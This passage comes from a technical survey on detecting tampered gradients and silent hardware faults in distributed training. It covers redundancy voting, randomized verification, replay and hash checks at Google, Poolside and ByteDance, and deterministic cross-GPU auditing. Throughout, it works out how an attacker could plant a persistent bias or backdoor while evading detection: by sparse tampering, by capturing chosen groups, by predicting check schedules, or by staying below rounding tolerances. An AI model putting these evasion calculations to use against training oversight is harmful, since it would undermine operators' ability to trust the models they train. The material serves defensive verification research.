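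For 1,000 workers with 100 corrupt, the expected numbers are:

| Copies of each gradient | Groups | Groups with a corrupt majority, on average | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 3 | 333 | 9 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 200 | 1.7 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 142 | 0.4 | 0.3% |

Rajput and colleagues tested three copies of each gradient computation on 45 workers, five of them corrupt, under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Used with the coordinate-wise median, the copies raised accuracy from 43.7% to 86.2% on CIFAR10 and from 8.6% to 59.5% on CIFAR100. Most of the improvement probably came from the majority vote rather than the median. When five corrupt workers are spread randomly across 15 groups of three, there is a better than even chance that no group has a corrupt majority, in which case the vote removes the whole attack before the median is applied.

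The proof is weaker than these results suggest. It assumes that fewer than one worker in 40 is corrupt and, as Konstantinidis and colleagues stress, that the corrupt workers are placed at random. If an attacker knew the groups and could choose which machines to compromise, 100 corrupt workers could capture 50 of the 333 groups, giving them 15% of the votes, more than they would have without any copies. DETOX also keeps the same groups throughout training, so a captured group can add the same bias at every step.

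Konstantinidis and colleagues use the disagreements to identify corrupt workers. One of their methods, Aspis+, changes the groups at every step, so a corrupt worker soon disagrees with many different workers. When the corrupt workers were chosen at random and had limited ability to collude, Aspis+ found all of them within about five steps. But several workers must still compute each gradient at every step, and even three copies would triple the computation in a training run.

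### Checking at random

A persistent bias is active for thousands of steps, so the operator doesn't have to check every step. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) proposes ordinary training with occasional checks at random steps. If up to f workers may be corrupt, f + 1 workers compute each gradient during a check. At least one of them is honest, so any tampering causes a disagreement. The server then gives the disputed examples to f more workers and excludes any worker whose gradient differs from the majority's.

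If the server checks each step with probability q, and a corrupt worker tampers with each step with probability p, the worker escapes for t steps with probability

(1 − qp)ᵗ.

Gupta and Vaidya calculate that the expected efficiency is at least 1 − q × 2f/(2f + 1), which is 0.99 for q = 0.01 and f = 100. This understates the computation the checks add, because it averages the efficiency of individual steps and ignores how much longer the checked ones take. A checked step needs at least 101 copies, so checking 1% of steps doubles the total computation. Gupta and Vaidya also mention that the server could recompute a gradient itself. If the server is trusted, one extra copy is enough.

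Suppose a trusted machine recomputes each worker's step with probability 0.001. This adds about 0.1% to the computation, or one spare worker per thousand. A device that tampers at every step is caught after 1,000 steps on average, and has about a 1% chance (0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰) of escaping for 4,600 steps. A bias of 0.01s on one worker among 1,024 takes about 10 million steps to equal the accumulated noise in the average. The checks would catch it long before then, as long as comparing the two results can reveal an error that small.

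The device can delay detection by tampering less often. Over 100,000 steps, the numbers are:

| Steps with tampering | Total bias if never caught | Average steps until caught | Chance of escaping for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000b | 1,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000b | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000b | 100,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100b | 1 million | 90% |

In a long enough run, the device tampers with 1,000 steps on average before it is caught, however it spaces them. Its chance of avoiding detection falls to one half after about 690 tampered steps.

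An attacker could compensate by making each error larger. If one worker among 1,024 tampers with 1,000 steps, errors of about 10s each can shift the sum of the average gradients as much as the noise of the whole run does. In a billion-parameter model, an error of 10s in one direction is still tiny compared with the full noise vector. Random checks therefore limit how often a device can tamper, but the operator needs another method, such as clipping, to limit the damage from each tampered step.

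Random checks catch a first bad device sooner when there are several. If 100 devices tamper at every step, the first is caught after about ten steps on average. Finding all 100 by random checks alone would take about 5,200 steps, but a sensible operator would stop the run after the first and test the other devices.

Two of Gupta and Vaidya's ideas are poorly suited to a persistent bias. They propose checking less often as the loss falls. A small bias may leave the loss low, and checks would then become rare late in training, when a backdoor is most likely to last. They also argue that a worker that eventually stops tampering does no harm, because training converges from any starting point. That may hold for a long run with a simple loss, but not when an attacker plants a backdoor shortly before training ends.

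### A protocol for workers that distrust one another

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, built random checks into a protocol for groups of strangers who pool their computers. It has no trusted server. At each step:

1. Each worker computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines. It divides the gradient into slices and broadcasts a hash of each slice. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
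2. Each worker collects one slice from everyone, checks it against the hashes, combines the copies with centered clipping, and sends back the result.
3. The workers jointly generate a random number that no one can predict or influence.
4. They use the number to choose a random direction and test whether the slices were combined correctly.
5. They also use it to choose validators and the workers to be checked. Instead of computing its own next gradient, a validator recomputes the gradient of the worker it is checking.
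6. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the other workers recompute the gradient. They exclude the worker if the report is correct and the validator if it is false.

The test in step 4 is easiest to understand for a plain average. The workers' differences from the computed average add up to zero only if that average is correct. If the sum isn't zero, projecting the differences onto a random direction almost certainly reveals the error. Each worker has to broadcast only one number per slice.

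The hashes in step 1 also prevent a worker from showing the validator one gradient and contributing another. This protection is weaker with an ordinary all-reduce, because the recipient of a partial sum cannot check it against a single worker's hash.

Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with 16 workers, seven of them corrupt. The attacks began at step 1,000, and the protocol usually excluded all seven within 150 steps. One validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which needed two. When the corrupt workers attacked only once every ten steps, the attacks lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at their peak, and the model recovered from all of them with one validator.

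They also trained ALBERT-large, a small language model, on 64 machines, 31 of them corrupt, with four validators. All 31 were removed within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. These tests used large, crude attacks. The researchers left the "A Little Is Enough" attack out of the language model test because the corrupt workers would have had to communicate more to coordinate it. But comparing hashes reveals an error of any size, so a smaller attack should be no harder to catch.

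In the ALBERT runs with 16 machines, the clipping took less than 3% of each 28.6-second step without an attack and less than 4% during one. These figures exclude the training computation lost to validation, which was one-sixteenth of the total with one validator. In a cluster of 1,000 workers, one validator would use 0.1% of the computation, but each worker would be checked about 60 times less often than in the experiment.

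### Keeping the choice of steps secret

Random checks fail if the device can predict them and compute the checked steps correctly. A fixed schedule, such as checking every thousandth step, would therefore not catch an attacker who knew it.

The solution is for the operator to record each result before choosing steps at random to check, so that the device has already committed to its answers. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on networks with up to 500,000 parameters. The trainer saves the state of the run every 50 steps and records hashes of the saved states. A verifier then draws ten of the 50-step segments and repeats them.

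A run in which a share x is fake passes the check with a probability of at most (1 − x)¹⁰. For x = 0.1 this is 35%, and 31% to 49% of such runs passed in the experiments. For x = 0.3 it is 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. The check caught every run with tampering at all steps. Catching 95% of runs that are 10% fake would take 29 segments. Random checks are well suited to persistent tampering but poorly suited to tampering with a single segment, which this check would find in only 1.5% to 12% of runs.

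Nguyen and colleagues also point out that if the verifier announces its draws during training and has a fixed number of them, the trainer can count them and cheat safely after the last one. They suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it, so the trainer learns nothing about future draws from past ones.

Checking after the run has ended is safer still. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records hashes during training, and the customer later picks parts of the run to recompute. If the customer starts checking during training, the provider can see the checks and may learn which parts the customer tends to choose. If 100 of 1,000 parts are corrupt, checking ten parts at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one corrupt part. The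 attacker's best response is to tamper with as few parts as possible, which also limits the accumulated bias.

To repeat a step later, the operator needs to have saved the weights, the batch, any random seeds and, if it also wants to check the update, the optimizer state. For a 70-billion-parameter model, saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take about 14 petabytes. AFTune saves them less often and reconstructs the states in between, but recording and hashing intermediate results still slowed the fine-tuning of two language models by 11% to 36%.

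An operator who mainly wants to check gradients could instead keep a spare group of accelerators one step behind the others. Once all workers have recorded hashes of their gradients, the operator picks one worker at random, and the spare group recomputes the gradient for that worker's batch before updating its own weights. The workers never learn which of them was checked, and the operator doesn't need to store the weights from every step.

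### When the checker runs the same code

All these calculations assume the checker hasn't been tampered with. A checker that runs the same tampered kernel will probably repeat the error. If all 201 of DRACO's copies ran that kernel, they would probably all return the same wrong answer.

Random checks take longer to catch tampering as more machines run the tampered kernel, and they never catch it if all machines do. Suppose a share φ of machines run that kernel, and the operator checks each worker with probability q at each step, picking the checker at random. Only a clean checker exposes the error, so a tampering worker goes undetected for 1/(q × (1 − φ)) steps on average. With q = 0.001, that is 2,000 steps if half the machines are affected and 10,000 if 90% are.

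A separate checker on a clean machine can easily catch tampering that affects every worker. If they all tamper at every step, one comparison is enough, whichever worker the operator picks. If the kernel tampers in one step out of 100, the checker needs about 100 comparisons on average. The checker can be slow because it makes so few comparisons. AFTune recomputes its samples in an enclave, an isolated part of an ordinary processor whose software the customer can verify remotely. For the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, checking four layers over 16 steps took about two minutes and no GPU time. In a datacenter, the checker should also have its own kernels and compiler, because an enclave runs whatever code the operator loads into it, including tampered code.

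That independence makes the results harder to compare, because a small bias can hide among ordinary rounding differences.

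## Replay and hash comparison in production training runs

Two healthy chips can compute different gradients from the same weights and data, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1. If the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result is −65,503, which FP16 cannot represent. It rounds to −65,504, so the final sum is 0.

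A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which their results are added varies. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives two reasons. GPU models have different numbers of processing units, so software splits the work differently, and memory delays change which threads run first. Even two runs on the same chip can differ if threads add to a shared total whenever they are ready. *DeepSeek-V4* describes these atomic additions as a frequent cause of nondeterminism in training.

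Developers can achieve bitwise determinism, in which the same computation always gives the same bits, by fixing the order of additions. Then even a single different bit in a repeated step shows that something went wrong. PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a project that rewrote kernels to fix the order of additions and lost about 20% of the speed of matrix multiplication. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS library with its own and reports minimal slowdown for fully deterministic training.

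### Google's replays and checksums

Google has used deterministic replay since its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) also describes scanning idle machines for faults and keeping spare machines ready. In earlier runs, finding a faulty machine could still take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupt.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model that Google trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs. The training system immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums of each device's intermediate results from the two runs. Like a hash, a checksum almost always changes if any of the data do, so a healthy device should produce the same checksums both times. A faulty device's errors spread to other devices, so the earliest mismatch presumably points to the source.

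The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these replays revealed real hardware corruption. At these rates, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 250 replays, and about 15 of them would reveal corruption. The system identified chips with intermittent faults within a few minutes.

A small persistent bias would probably never trigger a replay. *Gemini 2.5* does not name the metrics that trigger one, but a bias of 1% of the noise barely changes the loss or the length of the gradient. Xia and colleagues measured how often their alarms started a replay in two small language models. When a fault corrupted 100,000 values in the forward pass, the alarms caught 78% of cases in one model and 86% in the other. With ten corrupted values, they caught only 41% and 43%. One part of the detector recomputed the queries and keys, and it caught every direct fault there, however few values were wrong.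 Most of the missed faults were outside the recomputed part.

A replay also misses a tampered kernel that repeats its error exactly. It misses a chip that always makes the same mistake too, unless the system moves the work to another chip. The 94% of replays that found no corruption could include such cases, although most were probably false alarms.

### Poolside's weight hashes

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, trained its larger Laguna model on 6,144 GPUs, with several groups of GPUs each holding a full copy of the model. All copies start with the same weights and apply the same averaged gradient, so they should stay identical to the last bit. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the software periodically hashes each copy's weights and compares the hashes, without waiting for an alarm.

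In one run, Poolside traced gradient norms of up to about a million to a single machine with faulty arithmetic. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, where the values inside the network were smaller and the symptoms were subtle. The report presents this as an example of what hash checks catch, but operators would have noticed gradients that large anyway.

The software bugs that Poolside found are more relevant to a small bias. The hash checks exposed communication errors between GPUs, several sources of nondeterminism in the Muon optimizer, and a bug in the code that saves the optimizer state. That last bug left one copy of the model with its β factors, which control the optimizer's running averages, in a 64-bit format, while the other copies used 32 bits. If β is 0.9, the two versions differ by less than three parts in 100 million. This difference made one copy drift slowly away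 from the others, much as a tampered optimizer kernel on one worker would.

Yet comparing hashes across copies of the model can miss a far larger error in a gradient. If one of 1,024 workers adds a bias b to its gradient, all-reduce delivers the same extra b/1,024 to every copy. All copies then make the same wrong update, and their hashes match. The check can catch only errors that make the copies differ, such as a mistake in one copy's optimizer step. Muon multiplies matrices during that step, so a faulty chip has more chances to cause a mismatch than with Adam. The check also requires full copies of the model, which some training setups do not keep.

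*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source system that can also catch gradient errors. One worker sends a layer's inputs, the incoming gradient and the state of the random-number generator to all workers that hold the same part of the model. Each worker repeats the forward and backward pass and computes a 64-bit hash of the results. If more than half the hashes agree, the system treats the workers with different hashes as faulty. The inputs don't have to be correct, as long as every worker uses the same ones.

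Wang estimates that replaying one of 50 layers every 20 steps, with three variants of the input, would add about 0.3% to training time. If the system takes the layers in turn, it checks each one about every 1,000 steps. It would catch a bias of any size on a minority of workers, provided the bias changes at least one bit and the tampered device doesn't behave correctly during replays. Wang acknowledges that an error common to all workers "remains invisible".

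### ByteDance's replay tests

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats a fivefold jump in the loss or gradient norm as a sign of a fault. If the loss becomes undefined, the system stops training and runs NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, which finds only about 70% of silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters. Each machine then trains a reference model for one step with fixed weights and inputs, and the system checks that the results are bit-for-bit correct.

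If this test finds nothing, the system restarts training and then tries an older version of the code. As a last resort, it replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, it first forms six groups of four consecutive machines. It then regroups them by the remainder after dividing each machine's number by six. If the replay fails in the group with machines 12 to 15, and later in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine is number 13.

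Only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs required this replay. Resolving an incident with undefined values took 71 minutes on average and up to two hours. If all 9,600 GPUs in a job wait for 71 minutes, the operator loses about 11,400 GPU-hours. Wan and colleagues call the overhead significant.

These tests are too expensive to run without a reason, and a small bias would not give an operator one. If an operator did run the one-step test, it would reveal a biased machine among healthy ones. If all the machines shared the same compromise, the test would expose it only if the expected values came from clean software.

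Another ByteDance practice is more promising against a shared compromise. Engineers often install faster code during a job, and one job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days because of failures and such changes. After an update, they sometimes go back several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. This compares new software with old, so it could catch a tampered kernel that arrives with an update, even if every machine receives it. A changed gradient would probably alter the loss within a few steps. But the check fails if the old version contained the same tampering or the new kernel's tampering begins only after the replayed steps. It also can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate change in the order of additions.

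### Getting identical results from different GPUs

Replaying a step on another type of chip could expose errors that the original type would repeat, but even untampered results differ between chip types. Researchers have developed methods that work despite these differences, mainly for customers who do not trust the company that trains their model.

In the method by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer calculates in a 64-bit format and rounds the result of each operation to 32 bits. An auditor repeats the training on another GPU. The two GPUs' results differ so little that they usually round to the same number, but occasionally they fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, just as 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding for values that are not too close to a 32-bit number, and the auditor uses the log to round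 them the same way.

Both parties also hash the weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. Each hash in the tree covers the two below it, so the root at the top covers the whole run. If the two roots match, the parties agree on every saved state. If not, they compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and continue to the bottom. With 1,024 saved states, they find the first state on which they disagree in ten rounds. A judge then only has to repeat the training between that state and the previous one.

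The researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter language model GPT-2. The weights were identical for every pairing of three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storage is a bigger obstacle for large runs. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 MB per 512-token step, although the auditor had to correct only about 20 values. The log's size depends on the number of intermediate results, so with a million tokens per step, even this small model would need about 39 GB per step.

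A dishonest trainer could also bias the log by recording "down" for every value, and the auditor would copy the error. But the number of corrections would rise far above 20 per step, so an auditor who counted them would notice.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid the log by fixing the order of additions on all GPUs. Their library, RepOps, calculates the entries of a matrix product in parallel but always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order. It slowed training considerably:

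| Model and task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama-1B, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama-1B, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning with LoRA | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Verde settles disputes between two or more trainers that run the same job. This duplication at least doubles the computation, and with RepOps on A100s, two trainers would need about 3.3 times the normal computation for Llama-1B. If their final results differ, the trainers send a referee hashes of saved states from the run. The referee finds the first disagreement, and the trainers repeat that part of the run with more closely spaced hashes until they have narrowed the disagreement to one step. With 20 hashes per round, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the run.

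The trainers then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee looks for the first operation where their hashes differ and, if necessary, repeats only that one. This takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

Verde can catch a bias of any size if at least one trainer computes correctly. Two trainers with the same tampered copy of RepOps would get the same result, so no dispute would arise. Arun and colleagues recognize this risk and call for trainers that are unlikely to collude or have related faults. RepOps also works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer, so it does not yet fix the order of additions in an all-reduce.

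Badash and colleagues reproduced the GPU's unmodified arithmetic on an ordinary processor. They fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, to find out how these circuits add and round. For FP16, Ampere chips add eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all 16 at once and keep one more bit. The simulator matched the GPUs bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16×16 matrices.

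An operator could use this simulator to check matrix multiplications exactly without slowing down training, because the processor, though slow, has to repeat only a sample of them. The operator would probably also need to know the order in which a kernel combines these small products. The simulator does not yet cover attention or a complete training step.

### Finding a bias below the tolerance

Where exact agreement is impossible, the operator has to tolerate small differences. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set limits on these differences by measuring how much each operation's results normally vary among four GPU types. For transformers, the limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst case in rounding theory. Attacks designed to stay within the measured limits never succeeded in changing a model's output, while up to 2.4% succeeded under the theoretical limits. But each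 attack had to work in a single forward pass, and an error in training can build up over thousands of steps.

A test that judges each comparison separately will miss a bias well below its tolerance. Amazon's Plumbline, for instance, accepts gradient errors of up to four times the normal numerical noise. The operator can do better by keeping the differences and averaging them. Suppose a GPU and a reference compute the gradient of one parameter from the same weights and data, and ordinary rounding makes their results differ by random noise of standard deviation r. Tampering adds a constant b = 0.1r. By the growth law, the bias reaches five standard deviations when the number of comparisons is

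K = (5r/b)² = 2,500.

The signs of the differences alone are nearly as informative. About 54% would be positive instead of 50%, and this excess reaches five standard deviations after about 3,900 comparisons.

When the tampering affects many parameters, the operator needs far fewer comparisons. Suppose a million parameters each have a bias of 0.1r, some upward and some downward, and the operator doesn't know which. Each parameter's difference then has about a 50.3% chance of having the same sign in two comparisons. Over a million parameters, that gives about 3,200 more matches than the 500,000 expected by chance, an excess of more than six standard deviations, so two comparisons are enough.

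If rounding errors amount to 0.3% of the gradient's length, as in the earlier estimate for reference tests, r is about 0.003s, where s is the gradient noise. The bias of 0.01s from earlier examples is then more than three times r. If it affected one unknown parameter out of a billion, that parameter's average difference would reach eight standard deviations after about six comparisons, exceeding the roughly six that chance alone would produce somewhere among the billion. Detecting a bias spread over an unknown mixture of parameters would still take thousands of comparisons.

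Rounding errors on untampered hardware can favor one sign, as with FlashAttention. Tensor Cores, for example, cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, so their results tend to be slightly too close to zero. If a parameter's gradient stays positive for many steps, an untampered GPU will tend to compute lower values for it than a reference that rounds to the nearest number.

A consistent sign therefore justifies investigation but does not prove tampering. The operator could run the same comparison with a trusted build of the kernel on the same type of chip and see whether the difference remains. A simulator that also cuts off digits would remove this source of disagreement.

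### What an independent reference requires

A reference can repeat an error through any component it shares with the training run:

| Where the tampering is | Comparison that could repeat the error | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | The same chip again | The same software on another chip |
| Firmware or circuits of a chip model | Another chip of that model | A chip from another manufacturer |
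| Kernel library | The same library on another machine | Separately written kernels |
| Compiler | Different source code, same compiler | Code from another compiler |

To guard against all four, the reference needs a different chip, a different compiler and separately written kernels. The reference and the run being checked must also use the same weights, optimizer state, training examples and random numbers. The operator should compare one operation at a time, using recorded inputs, because harmless differences can otherwise grow from layer to layer. Large runs split these inputs among many GPUs, so the operator first has to match each piece with the corresponding part of the reference. Jiang and colleagues also point out this difficulty.

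The records used for replay must be trustworthy. If tampered software changes the weights between two steps, a reference run that starts from the changed weights will reproduce the next step perfectly and miss the tampering. The operator therefore has to check, for example by comparing hashes, that each step starts with exactly the weights and optimizer state the previous step produced.

DeepSeek's deterministic kernels produce bitwise identical results in pre-training, post-training and inference, so they could provide a partial cross-check. An operator with such kernels could compare the forward pass in training with the same computation in the inference software. This comparison would miss a bias that a kernel adds only to the gradients, because inference has no backward pass. It could also miss tampering in any library that the training and inference software share.

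The checks at Google, Poolside and ByteDance mostly rerun or compare each company's own production software. Plumbline is closer to an independent reference, but Amazon uses it before long runs, so it would not detect a kernel that starts tampering later.
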